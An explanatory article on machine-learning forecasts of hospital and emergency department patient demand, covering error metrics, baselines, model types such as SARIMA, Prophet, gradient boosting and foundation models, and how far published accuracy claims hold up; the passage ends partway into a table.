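# Machine-learning forecasts of hospital patient demand: how reliable published accuracy claims are across clinics and periods

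## What do hospitals forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Hospital demand forecasting uses past records to estimate how many patients will come to a hospital or clinic, how many of them will need a bed and how many will have to wait for one. Most of the research concerns the emergency department (ED), called A&E in the United Kingdom, which treats unscheduled urgent patients. Urgent care clinics, which take walk-in patients with less severe problems, face the same difficulty on a smaller scale because they must staff a shift before they know who will come. Managers have long relied on averages, the calendar and their own judgment. Researchers now offer them statistical models and machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data without a person writing the rules. To interpret an accuracy figure for any such model, a reader needs to know what it forecasts, how far ahead, and what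 the researchers compared it with.

Crowding makes these forecasts urgent. The president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, quoted in Church's *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (2026), said that more than 170,000 people spent over 12 hours in English A&E departments in October 2026. Extra staff alone may not fix this. The National Audit Office, England's public spending auditor, found in *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* (2026) that A&E resources had grown without a proportionate gain in performance, and it pointed to full wards as a likely limit. A forecast of A&E arrivals therefore covers only part of the problem.

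### The quantities

Arrivals are the patients who come to a department in an hour or a day. Admissions are the patients who get an inpatient bed, and discharges are the patients who leave one. Occupancy is the number of patients in beds at a given moment, often midnight. Tonight's occupancy equals last night's plus the day's admissions minus the day's discharges. Boarding is the number of admitted patients still waiting in the ED because no inpatient bed is free. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, advises limiting boarding to four hours, and *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models* (2025) links long boarding to higher mortality and more medical errors.

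These counts have different causes. Arrivals depend on the weekday, the season and which infections are circulating. Discharges can be delayed, according to the NAO, while patients wait for the pharmacy to pack their take-home medicine or for a place in a care home. Boarding is even harder to forecast because it is a small difference between two large flows. If 60 patients need beds and 55 beds come free, five patients board. A forecast that is 5% too low on patients (57) and 5% too high on beds (about 58) would predict no boarding.

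Eyles, Redaniel and colleagues (2022) used one family of statistical models to forecast unplanned admissions at a Bristol hospital and the beds those patients occupied, over the same six weeks in early 2020 (*Can we accurately forecast non-elective bed occupancy and admissions in the NHS?*). The average error was 8.66% for admissions and 15.57% for occupancy. For surgical patients who stayed under 48 hours, around 21 admissions a day, the average error was 44%. The test ended in mid-March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, which may have made the later forecasts less accurate.

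Occupancy is not always the harder target. Fattouh, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting hospital bed occupancy*, forecast it up to 180 days ahead at the University of Freiburg's medical center, with average errors of only 3.2% to 3.5%. But they were solving a rather different forecasting problem from the one in Bristol, because their occupancy count included planned patients, whose weekly pattern the hospital sets, and the Bristol count left them out.

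The best method for forecasting one patient count may not be the best for another. In *Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms* (2026), a machine-learning method did best on total admissions and a classical statistical method did best on the most complex cases, though the margins were small.

### From single patients to a count

Some models estimate the probability that an individual patient already in the department will need a bed. A bed planner cares more about how many patients will be admitted than which ones, and adding up the probabilities gives the expected number. If three patients have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected number of admissions is 1.5.

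The same probabilities also give the chance of each possible total, provided one patient's admission does not affect another's. UCL CORU's *3a. Prepare group snapshots from patient snapshots*, a tutorial from a research unit at University College London, uses an example of twelve patients who each have a 0.2 chance of admission. The expected total is 2.4 beds. There is about a 7% chance that nobody needs a bed and a 28% chance that exactly two patients do. The chance that five or more do is also about 7%, so a planner who holds four beds would run short roughly one time in fourteen. The tutorial is part of the free software that King, Gillham and colleagues (2025) describe in *patientflow*.

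A working system must also account for patients who will be admitted after the forecast window and for those who have not yet arrived. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built for a London teaching hospital. The system estimates each patient's chance of admission, then adjusts it for the chance that the admission falls within the next four or eight hours. It then adds a distribution for the number of people who will arrive and be admitted within that window.

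A model can predict well for individual patients and still give a poor forecast of the number of beds needed. Researchers usually score patient-level models by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who was admitted above one who was not. Because AUROC measures only ranking, halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged but would halve the forecast number of beds.

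In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) tested a model for planned surgery on both individual patients and daily bed totals. In a live trial, its predictions for individual patients reached a respectable AUROC of 0.88. Summed into daily intensive-care beds, those predictions beat the hospital's booking system at two sites and did clearly worse at the third. The trial lasted three weeks and included 81 intensive-care admissions, too few to establish whether the model or the booking system was more accurate at any one site.

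### How far ahead

A forecast's horizon, or how far ahead it looks, has to be at least as long as the notice a decision requires. Calling in extra staff or opening an overflow room requires hours of notice. The hospital in *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2025) chose a six-hour horizon for such responses and a 24-hour horizon for the daily staffing plan, although, according to the paper, nobody yet knows which is most useful in practice.

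A seven-day forecast is suited to adjusting shifts. In *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting*, Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues (2026) tested seven-day forecasts because most EDs, including their own in Florida, plan staffing weekly. Planning rosters and leave requires forecasts weeks to months ahead, so Fattouh and colleagues included a 90-day forecast. Hospitals need forecasts years ahead to plan new buildings.

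Many hospitals staff a shift in two steps. In the emergency department studied in *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025), managers fixed the basic nurse roster four to six weeks in advance and called in "surge" nurses, at higher pay, one day before the shift. The researchers built a forecast for each decision. The later forecast could also use the current number of patients and the weather forecast, but its typical error was only about 11% smaller. Apparently, most of the predictable variation between shifts in that department followed the calendar.

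### Scoring one week

In this invented example, a model forecasts a clinic's arrivals on Sunday night for each of the next seven days. The last two rows of the table show the counts from the same weekday one week and 52 weeks earlier.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual arrivals | 120 | 104 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Model's forecast | 114 | 106 | 97 | 100 | 95 | 82 | 80 |
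| Size of the miss | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Same day last week | 112 | 108 | 94 | 101 | 94 | 85 | 78 |
| Same day last year | 108 | 96 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 70 |

Write *e* for the size of each day's miss, *y* for the actual count and *n* for the number of days.

Mean absolute error: MAE = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ÷ n

Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n]

Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = 100 × (e₁/y₁ + e₂/y₂ + … + eₙ/yₙ) ÷ n

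Percentage improvement = 100 × (baseline's error − model's error) ÷ baseline's error

The misses add up to 42 patients, so the MAE is 42 ÷ 7 = 6.0 patients a day. Their squares add up to 494, including 400 from Sunday, so the RMSE is √(494 ÷ 7) = 8.4 patients. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and a wide gap between them is a sign that a few days had much larger misses than the rest. The MAPE is the average of each miss as a percentage of that day's count, from 5.0% on Monday and 1.9% on Tuesday through 20% on Sunday, which comes to 5.9%.

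Percentage errors allow comparison between a small clinic and a large hospital, but they can reverse a ranking based on errors in patient numbers. Hu and colleagues compared their early forecast with a similar one from another ED. Theirs had a lower RMSE (11.3 patients against 16.4) but a higher MAPE (13.4% against 9.6%). They call the lower RMSE a notable improvement, but it may only reflect smaller patient counts, which tend to produce smaller absolute errors.

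Some studies also report how often a forecast falls within a margin of error that staff could handle. Huang and colleagues used margins of 5, 10, 15 and 20 patients. The invented model comes within five patients on five days out of seven, but this score does not show how large the error was on Sunday.

### Compared with what?

An MAE of 6.0 can't be judged by itself, because a clinic with very regular arrivals might do as well with no model. Careful studies therefore include a baseline, a simple rule to compare the model against. Common choices are the count from the same day last week or last year, a moving average of recent days, and last year's count plus a fixed percentage for growth. Hospitals use such rules in practice. The London bed planners used a six-week rolling average, and the Bristol hospital projected forward from the previous year's growth in demand.

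Each rule is applied to the invented week from earlier, on the same Sunday night. The moving-average forecast for every day of that week is 96 patients, the mean of the previous seven days.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | Model's improvement in MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.0 | 8.4 | 5.9% | |
| Same day last year | 12.0 | 14.2 | 12.0% | 50% |
| Seven-day moving average | 8.6 | 11.6 | 8.5% | 30% |
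| Same day last week | 8.0 | 9.9 | 8.0% | 25% |
| Last year plus 5% | 7.6 | 10.9 | 7.6% | 21% |
| Last year plus 10% | 4.5 | 8.8 | 4.5% | −33% |

The model's forecasts are the same in every row, but its makers could truthfully advertise that it cuts the error by half or by a fifth, depending on the baseline. Last year's raw count is a weak baseline here because the clinic has grown, so any method that accounts for growth would look good by comparison. The moving average is also weak because it ignores weekdays, which makes its Monday forecast wrong by 24 patients.

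The last row shows a forecast that a manager could have made by adding 10% to last year's counts, after seeing recent weeks run about 10% above last year's. This rule has a lower MAE than the model, but the comparison is fair only if the manager chose 10% before seeing the week's results. Choosing it afterwards would be a form of leakage. The model still has the lower RMSE, because it missed the busy Sunday by 20 patients and the rule missed it by 23. Which of the two is better depends on whether many small misses are worse for the clinic than one large one.

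Published improvements over a baseline vary in the same way. King, Farrington and colleagues tested the London system's forecasts of admissions in the eight hours after 4 p.m. Before the pandemic, the system's MAE was 4.0 admissions, against 6.5 for the rolling average, an improvement of 38%. With models built on pandemic data, the figures were 4.2 and 4.9, an improvement of 14%. The improvement shrank mainly because the rolling average's MAE fell. As a percentage of actual admissions, however, the system's error rose from 17% to 30%. The rolling average was at some disadvantage in both periods, because the hospital had designed it for whole days and the researchers had to adapt it to an evening.

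The Bristol researchers reported that their admissions forecast was more accurate than the hospital's own on 95.6% of days, though the hospital already considered that method too coarse for daily planning. Many forecasting studies don't compare their model with any benchmark. *Looking for the crystal ball in unscheduled care* (Shi, Rostami-Tabar and Gartner, 2025) reviewed 156 studies and found that only 63% made such a comparison.

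## How do the models turn past counts into a forecast?

A crude way to forecast patient numbers is to reuse last week's count, assuming that next Monday will resemble last Monday. Most statistical and machine-learning methods keep some version of that assumption and add corrections for a recent surge, a growing clinic or a public holiday. An analyst using SARIMA or Prophet chooses the form of the equation in advance, while software that fits decision trees or neural networks works out much of that form from the data.

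### SARIMA and vector autoregression

In the invented example above, the clinic had 120 arrivals on Monday, eight more than on the Monday before. Suppose its records show that about half of such a surplus carries over to the next day. The forecast for Tuesday is then the previous Tuesday's 108 plus 4, or 112. In symbols, with yₜ for the count on day t:

yₜ = yₜ₋₇ + φ(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₈) + εₜ

The weight φ (phi) is the share that carries over, here 0.5. The last term, εₜ (epsilon), is the surprise, the part that past counts could not predict. Only 104 patients came on Tuesday, so the surprise was −8.

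SARIMA, short for seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average, generalizes this equation. "Autoregressive" refers to the weights on past counts. "Integrated" refers to the use of differences, such as this Monday's count minus last Monday's. "Moving average" is a confusing name for weights on past surprises: with a weight of 0.3, Tuesday's surprise of −8 would take 2.4 patients off Wednesday's forecast. The full form, which *Prediction of pulmonary tuberculosis case trends among older adults in Chongqing* applies to monthly disease counts, works equally well for daily arrivals:

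Φ(Bᴸ) φ(B) (1 − Bᴸ)ᴰ (1 − B)ᵈ yₜ = Θ(Bᴸ) θ(B) εₜ

B shifts a series back one step, so Byₜ is yesterday's count and B⁷yₜ is the count a week ago. L is the length of the season, which is 7 for a weekly pattern in daily data. Lowercase φ and θ (theta) are the weights on recent counts and recent surprises, and the capital letters are the weights on counts and surprises from whole seasons ago. The exponents d and D are how many times the analyst takes ordinary and seasonal differences. In this notation, the Tuesday forecast comes from (1 − φB)(1 − B⁷)yₜ = εₜ.

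Researchers write a model's settings as a row of numbers. In *Dynamics and Forecasting of Emergency Department Presentations*, Sas, Popescu and colleagues (2026) fitted a SARIMA(1,0,5)(0,0,1)₇ model, with a flag for public holidays, to daily arrivals at a hospital in Craiova, Romania. The first bracket means that the model uses the previous day's count, no differencing and the five latest forecast errors. The second means that its only seasonal term is the forecast error from a week earlier. Since the model has no weekly differencing, its weekday pattern comes entirely from last week's errors and would fade in forecasts much more than a week ahead.

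SARIMA follows one series, but the number of patients boarding in an ED also depends on how full the wards are and how much surgery the hospital has planned. Vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series together, each from the recent past of all of them:

Yₜ = c + A₁Yₜ₋₁ + A₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + AₚYₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

Yₜ is now a list of numbers, one for each series, and each A is a grid of weights. The row for boarding, written out for one day of history, would be:

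boarding today = constant + a × boarding yesterday + b × hospital patients yesterday + c × surgeries yesterday + surprise

The hospital count and the surgery count have matching rows, so the model forecasts its own inputs. The drawback is the number of weights it needs. Four series with four days of history need 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 weights, and a fifth would raise that to 100.

*Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models* describes such a model, which researchers at UC San Diego Health built for two emergency departments. They tried histories of one to ten days, settled on four, and re-estimated the weights every morning. They credit the four-day history with capturing weekly patterns, but four days do not reach back to the same weekday, so the model's weekday–weekend flag and the surgical schedule seem likelier explanations.

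### Prophet

Prophet is free software from Facebook that treats a forecast as a sum. Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, give the equation as:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + εₜ

Here g is the trend, s the repeating seasonal patterns and h the effect of holidays. For a clinic with a trend level of 100 patients, the model might add 14 for a Monday, 6 for winter and 25 for a public holiday, giving a forecast of 145.

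The trend is usually a straight line that can bend at certain dates. Taylor and Letham often allow one possible bend a month and penalize each bend, so that most of them shrink to almost nothing. Each seasonal pattern is a sum of waves:

s(t) = Σ [aₙ cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ sin(2πnt/P)]

The period P is 7 days for the weekly pattern and 365.25 days for the yearly one. Taylor and Letham found that three pairs of waves usually suffice for the weekly pattern and ten for the yearly one. Three pairs, together with the overall level, can reproduce any seven-day pattern exactly. Ten pairs produce a fairly smooth yearly curve, so sudden changes around holidays such as Christmas need separate holiday terms. An analyst can extend a holiday's effect to the days around it, which suits clinics where patients put off care until the holiday is over.

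Taylor and Letham call Prophet's method curve fitting, and they acknowledge that it gives up some advantages of models like SARIMA. A surge yesterday barely changes tomorrow's forecast, because Prophet fits its curve to years of data. This matters little for a roster due in two months, but it makes Prophet poorly suited to following a flu outbreak. Prophet also extends the trend in a straight line after the last observation. In one of Taylor and Letham's examples, it missed a recent change of trend and picked it up only with three more months of data. Prophet remains common in hospital studies, although a 2026 notice with the software limits future work to maintenance.

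### Trees and tables

Random forests and gradient boosting have no built-in way to represent time, so a researcher must first turn the series into a table in which each row is a day and each column is something known about that day. *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting* (Vollmer, Glampson and colleagues, 2021) includes a few rows of its table for the ED at St Mary's Hospital in London, and some of the columns are below.

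| Date in 2014 | Arrivals | Yesterday | Same day last week | Average of previous week | Weekday | School holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | 198 | 218 | 223 | 199.6 | Thursday | No |
| 11 April | 183 | 198 | 189 | 196.0 | Friday | No |
| 12 April | 172 | 183 | 187 | 195.1 | Saturday | Yes |
| 13 April | 185 | 172 | 195 | 193.0 | Sunday | Yes |

The model predicts the arrivals column from the other columns. Past counts used as inputs are called "lags". Each day's arrivals appear again in the next row as "yesterday", and the rolling average adds a new day and drops the oldest. The full table also had columns for rain, temperature, Google searches for "flu" and the Notting Hill Carnival, which takes place near the hospital.

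*Forecasting Patient Demand at Urgent Care Clinics using Machine Learning* (Maddigan and Susnjak, 2022) uses a shorter list of inputs for two clinics in Auckland, New Zealand, because its forecasts look three months ahead, too far to know the weather. The inputs are the counts from 7, 14, 364, 728 and 1,092 days earlier, the week number, a public-holiday flag and the level of COVID-19 restrictions. Each lag is a whole number of weeks, so Mondays line up with Mondays. School holidays have no flag because the previous year's count usually reflects them already, though it doesn't when term dates change.

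A decision tree sorts past days using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day was a public holiday and, if not, whether the previous week's count was above 140. Each path ends in a group of similar days, and their average count is the forecast. A single deep tree fits random variation in its training data too closely, so a random forest builds hundreds of trees, each from a random selection of days and inputs, and averages their forecasts. The result is always an average of past counts, so it cannot exceed the highest count on record, which is a problem for a growing clinic.

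Gradient boosting grows its trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain:

new forecast = old forecast + learning rate × next tree's correction

If the starting forecast is 100 patients and a certain kind of day brings 120, the gap is 20. With a learning rate of 0.1, which the San Diego team used for XGBoost, the first tree closes a tenth of that gap and raises the forecast to 102. The second closes a tenth of what remains and raises it to 103.8. After ten trees the gap is about 7, and after 100 it is almost zero, provided every tree separates that kind of day from others. Small steps make it easier to stop before the trees start fitting noise. The San Diego team stopped after five rounds without improvement and allowed at most 100 rounds. In a later account of the Auckland work, Susnjak and Maddigan (2023) used software to try 100, 500 and 1,000 trees for CatBoost and keep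 the number that did best on held-out parts of the training data.

### Neural networks and foundation models

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, takes in the counts in order and carries a set of numbers forward from each day to the next. Each of those numbers, c, changes daily by the same rule:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

The term gₜ is new information from today's inputs. Two "gates", each between 0 and 1, control how the stored value c changes: fₜ sets how much of the old value to keep, and iₜ sets how much of the new information to add. If f stays at 0.9, 48% of an old value is left after a week; at 0.99, 93% is left. The network recalculates the gates each day, using weights learned in training. In principle, it can keep the level of a flu wave for weeks and discard a single unusual day. A third gate controls how much of c enters the forecast.

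A researcher using an LSTM does not have to choose the lags, but the model has many weights to learn from a short record. Eight years of daily counts is only about 2,900 values.

Foundation models are meant to get around that shortage. Developers train such a model on a large collection of unrelated time series, adjusting its weights until it predicts their next values well. A hospital then supplies its recent counts, and the model forecasts the next ones without any training on the hospital's data. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) uses the usual name for this, zero-shot inference.

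*How Good Are Time-Series Foundation Models for Pedestrian Crowd Count Forecasting* (2026) describes Google's TimesFM as a decoder-only transformer, the same design as many language models. TimesFM cuts the history into short stretches, called patches, and computes how relevant each earlier patch is to what comes next. If the history has a peak every Monday, the forecast will tend to have one too, without any change to the model's weights.

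The amount of past data given to a model affects its accuracy. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), TimesFM's percentage error on a non-hospital dataset called EdgeTraffic fell from 36% with 180 past values to 21% with 1,260, then rose to 22.5% with 2,460.

TimesFM takes a single series, so by itself it has no information about planned surgery or full wards. An add-on called XReg fits simple linear models to these outside inputs and combines the results with TimesFM's own forecast. Adding XReg cut the one-day RMSE at the larger San Diego hospital from 14.5 boarding patients to 8.7. But XReg needs future values of those inputs, so someone has to forecast tomorrow's ward occupancy first.

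### Forecasting many days ahead

A model that forecasts one day ahead can forecast further by using its own forecast in place of the next day's count. On Monday night, the invented clinic's forecast for Tuesday was 112 patients, four more than the previous Tuesday. The forecast for Wednesday was therefore the previous Wednesday's 94 plus half of 4, or 96. Tuesday's forecast turned out to be 8 too high, which made Wednesday's forecast 4 higher than it would have been with Tuesday's actual count. This happened to help, since 100 patients came on Wednesday, but on average such errors make the later forecast less accurate.

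Each day's error is φ times the previous day's error plus a new surprise. If the surprises are independent and each has variance s², the variance of the error h days ahead, for up to a week, is:

s²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾)

Error builds up quickly when the model depends heavily on its latest values. With φ = 0.5, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is only 15% larger on day seven than on day one. With φ = 0.9, it doubles over the same period. If surpluses carried over in full (φ = 1), it would grow with the square root of the number of days, reaching 2.6 times its starting size by day seven.

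The San Diego VAR shows the milder pattern. At the larger hospital, its RMSE rose by less with each further day, from 8.8 boarding patients one day ahead to 11.0 at two days, 12.1 at three and 12.6 at four.

In Auckland, Susnjak and Maddigan forecast 91 days at a time, partly from the counts 7 and 14 days earlier. In the first week of a forecast, both were real counts. In the second week the 7-day count was itself a forecast, and from the third week both were. The researchers warn of "compounding errors", yet they found the errors fairly stable until about day 85. This is probably because the models also used counts from about a year earlier, and the count from 364 days earlier is always known in a 91-day forecast. The researchers suggest that the forecasts may begin to deteriorate around day 85. Christmas is another possible explanation for the larger errors after that, since it fell in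 the last week of every October-to-December forecast, and three of the twelve test forecasts covered those months.

A tree model for boarding can't forecast its other inputs, so the San Diego team used the VAR to forecast them, including the hospital count, and fed the results to XGBoost. An alternative is to train a separate model for each horizon, using only what is known on the day the forecast is made. This avoids feeding forecasts back in, but requires more models and older inputs.

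### Combining models

An ensemble combines several forecasts into one. The Auckland researchers tried three ways of doing it:

- Their averaging model took five forecasts, discarded the highest and the lowest, and averaged the other three.
- Their voting model took a weighted average of CatBoost, a random forest and Prophet. Despite the name, nothing in it resembles an election.
- Their stacking model used the same three forecasts as inputs to another model, which learned how to combine them.

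Stacking can rely too heavily on a model that has memorized its training data, because that model looks more accurate on those data than it will be in use. To avoid this, Vollmer and colleagues trained their stack only on forecasts for days that the underlying models had not trained on.

The benefit of averaging follows from a short calculation. Suppose m models are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over time. Each model's error has variance s², and any two models' errors have correlation r, so their covariance is rs². The error of the average is the sum of the m errors divided by m. The variance of that sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

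variance of the average = [m × s² + m(m − 1) × rs²] ÷ m²

= s²[1/m + r(m − 1)/m]

= s²(r + (1 − r)/m)

The variance falls to s²/m if the errors are unrelated (r = 0), but stays at s² however many models there are if the errors are identical (r = 1). The table gives the typical error of the average when each model's typical error is 10 patients.

| Number of models | r = 0.2 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
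| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| No limit | 4.5 | 9.5 |

Three fairly independent models cut the error by almost a third. Three similar ones cut it by about 3%, and adding more hardly helps.

Hospital models are usually closer to the second case, since they train on the same counts and make similar errors when demand changes unexpectedly. At the larger Auckland clinic, the voting model's RMSE from 2017 to 2019 was about 8% below the average RMSE of its three member models. Under the formula, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.75, although the three models weren't equally accurate and may not have been weighted equally. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the models share. If every model forecasts 10 patients too many after a lockdown begins, their average will also be 10 too high.

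An ensemble does not always beat its best member. In Vollmer and colleagues' results for St Mary's, the stacked model had an MAE of 14.5 patients, against 14.3 for one-day forecasts from the best single model, a plain linear regression. Yet they describe stacked forecasts as more accurate than any single model. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researchers could identify the best one only after the test, and a hospital choosing in advance might have picked a worse one.

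### Easter Monday 2018

Maddigan and Susnjak examine in detail one of their Auckland forecasts, for Easter Monday, 2 April 2018. CatBoost forecast 167 patients and the random forest forecast 153. The clinic had 154.

The researchers explained CatBoost's forecast using SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a forecast and the model's average forecast among the inputs. The average was 127.5 patients and this forecast was 167.29 before rounding, so the inputs together added 39.8. The holiday flag alone added about 24.

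| Input | Value that day | Usual value | Effect on CatBoost's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public holiday | Yes | No | About +24 |
| Count 1,092 days earlier | 167 | 115 | Large increase |
| Count 7 days earlier | 157 | 135 | Increase |
| Count 364 days earlier | 137 | 135 | Slight increase |
| Count 728 days earlier | 105 | 120 | Slight decrease |
| Week number | 14 | | Slight decrease |

The count from 1,092 days earlier normally ranks only fourth in importance, but it had a large effect here because it also came from an Easter Monday, 6 April 2015. Easter moves from year to year, so the days 364 and 728 days before Easter Monday 2018 were ordinary Mondays. CatBoost therefore had both a holiday flag and a high count from an earlier Easter. It may have added too much for that reason, though one day is not enough to tell.

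The random forest had the same inputs. The researchers used LIME to explain its forecast, which fits a simple model to similar cases. The holiday flag again had the largest effect, but last week's count had a slightly larger effect than the one from 2015. Both methods describe how a model arrived at its forecast, not why 154 people went to the clinic.

A plain average of the two forecasts would have been 160, six patients too many. CatBoost was off by 13 and the random forest by one.

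## What accuracy do published studies report?

Most published forecasts of daily emergency department arrivals have an average error of between 3% and 15%. The abstract of a 2023 review by Silva, Pereira and colleagues, *Predicting hospital emergency department visits accurately*, includes the phrase "errors below 10%". They searched PubMed, Web of Science and Scopus for papers published after 2015 and up to May 2021, found 223 records, and kept seven studies after screening.

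The review's main text does not fully support the "below 10%" error in its abstract. The best models' MAPE runs from 2.63% to 12.79%, with most results around 5%. One ED with 40 patients a day had an error of 12.3%. In another study (Calegari and colleagues, 2016), one model's error was 2.91% a day ahead and 10.67% a week ahead. Silva and colleagues also screened out some harder problems, including children's EDs and hourly forecasts, which tend to have large percentage errors. The seven studies tried 20 different models between them, but the review highlights only the best one from each. An error below 10% is therefore roughly what the best model in a study achieves on daily counts at a fairly large ED.

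Gul and Celik's review (2020) was much larger, covering 102 studies by Sas and colleagues' count. According to Huang and colleagues, it reported errors under 15% for traditional statistical models, which often predicted sudden, irregular changes poorly. Jones and colleagues (2008) had errors within that range when they forecast up to 30 days ahead at three American hospitals. Vollmer and colleagues give those errors as 9% to 13%, depending on the hospital.

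Porto and Fogliatto (2024) compiled a longer list of results in *Enhanced forecasting of emergency department patient arrivals*. For forecasts three to seven days ahead, 17 earlier studies reported MAPEs from 3.03% to 38%. Excluding one study that reported 31% to 38%, the highest is 15.3%. For forecasts eight to 45 days ahead, the range is 2.01% to 12.8%.

Forecasts should get worse further ahead, yet the longer horizons have the lower range of errors, partly because the studies forecast different things. According to *A systematic review of the modelling of patient arrivals in emergency departments*, Bergs and colleagues (2014) forecast monthly totals, and their errors of 2.63% to 4.76% are among the lowest at the longer horizon. Busy and quiet days largely cancel out over a month, which tends to make percentage errors smaller.

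The same problem seems to affect the entries for Jilani and colleagues (2019). Their percentage error falls from 3–7% at the shorter horizon to 2–3% at the longer one, while their RMSE rises from 6–17 patients to 57–168. An error about ten times as large can be a smaller percentage only if the patient total is far larger, so the longer-horizon figures presumably cover weeks or months. If so, 2–3% is not the likely error for a single day's arrivals.

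### Which reviews checked the quality of the studies?

The reviews from 2025 and 2026 are more useful on how researchers test their models than on how accurate the models are. Shi and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science for work published between 2000 and June 2023, concentrating on journals of operational research and management science, and kept 156 papers from an initial 4,856 records. In 60% of these papers, the researchers did not use cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data. Shi and colleagues think this omission probably makes the models look more accurate than they are. Most of the papers used data from one hospital or region, and only 35 used national or international data.

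In *Machine learning with environmental predictors to forecast hospital visits and admissions*, Monteiro Martins, Coz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 studies, published from 2012 onwards, that used data such as temperature and air pollution. They found the studies by searching PubMed, Embase and IEEE Xplore, and rated them with PROBAST, a checklist for flaws that could distort a prediction model's results. Many studies had a high risk of bias, for reasons including poorly handled missing values and inadequately defined outcomes. A high rating is a reason to distrust a study's reported error, but a hospital cannot work out from the rating how much to add to that error.

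Nkhwashu, Ofusori and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Machine Learning in Emergency Care Units*, used GRADE, a scheme for judging how certain a body of evidence is. Their search of five databases returned 1,257 articles on a subject much broader than demand forecasting, including triage. The review lists a lack of generalizability and incomplete datasets among the limitations of this work. Hosseini, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of machine learning in emergency departments*, searched several databases up to January 2024, included 84 studies and also found problems with generalizability. Much of their evidence concerns predictions for individual patients, so it bears only indirectly on forecasts of patient counts.

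*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026) covers 32 studies of waiting times, occupancy, boarding and related measures. Most used past data from a single site. Few researchers tested their model at another hospital or in a later period, and no method was consistently the best.

A study of several hospitals may not show whether a model works elsewhere. In the review that lists Bergs and colleagues, nine of the 35 studies name or count more than one hospital as their setting. But researchers can fit a separate model to each hospital, which shows only that the method can be refitted. To test whether a finished model works at another hospital, they would have to build it at one and run it unchanged at the other.

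### LSTM errors from 5% to 17%

Studies that use the same method can report very different errors. Huang and colleagues report that Ming and colleagues (2025) forecast daily ED arrivals using an LSTM with a MAPE of 4.87%. Huang and colleagues' own LSTM had a MAPE of 17.27% in Florida. Other results fall in between. Yousefi and colleagues (2020) had errors of 4.89% one day ahead and 6.31% seven days ahead, according to Silva and colleagues. In *Performance evaluation of emergency department patient arrivals* (2021), an LSTM had errors of 8.04% for the current day and 8.91% a week ahead.

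Several differences could have produced the gap between 4.87% and 17.27%:

- **Site.** The Florida ED sees only about 85 patients a day, and percentage errors tend to be larger in small departments.
- **Horizon.** The Florida forecasts covered a full week. Calegari and colleagues' results show how much harder that can be than forecasting tomorrow.
- **Period.** The Florida data ran from 2017 to 2025 and included the pandemic. At the four EDs in *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume*, the average error was 3.88% before COVID-19 and 15.21% during it.
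- **Inputs and training.** Ming and colleagues' title mentions weather, internet searches and stock prices. The Florida models had only the calendar and past counts, and learned from one year at a time, which is a short record for a neural network.

The length of the test period matters too. Among the studies that Silva and colleagues reviewed, test periods ranged from 28 to 589 days. Jiang and colleagues tested one neural network on six separate 28-day periods at the same hospital, and its error varied from 3.97% to 8.12%. If they had tested only one of those periods, they could have reported an error at either end of that range.

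The choice of an LSTM probably explains the smaller part of the gap. The best methods in the Florida test had an error of 13.8%, so switching to one of them would have removed about 3.5 of the 12.4 percentage points that separate the two studies. The rest must come from other differences, but nobody can say how much each contributed without running both models on both sets of data.

A method's ranking can also change with the forecast horizon within one hospital. Etu, Monplaisir and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Forecasting Models*, forecast arrivals at a Detroit ED using data from 2019 and 2020. An LSTM was the most accurate model at longer horizons but was less accurate at short ones than Holt–Winters, a classical method that continually updates its estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern.

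### Three simulated hospitals

*Forecasting Emergency Room Patient Volumes Using Extreme Gradient Boosting: A Comparative Study Across Hospitals* (Huang, Hardin and Prakash, 2025) compares three simulated hospitals. Its data came from the dataset-sharing website Kaggle and consisted of 300 rows, covering 100 days of patient counts for each hospital from 1 January to 9 April 2024. The abstract discloses this. The researchers trained XGBoost on the earlier days and tested it on the last fifth, or about 20 days per hospital.

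They scored the forecasts partly by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of always forecasting the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| Simulated hospital | XGBoost's R² | XGBoost's RMSE | Best baseline's RMSE | Improvement in RMSE |
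|---|---|---|---|---|
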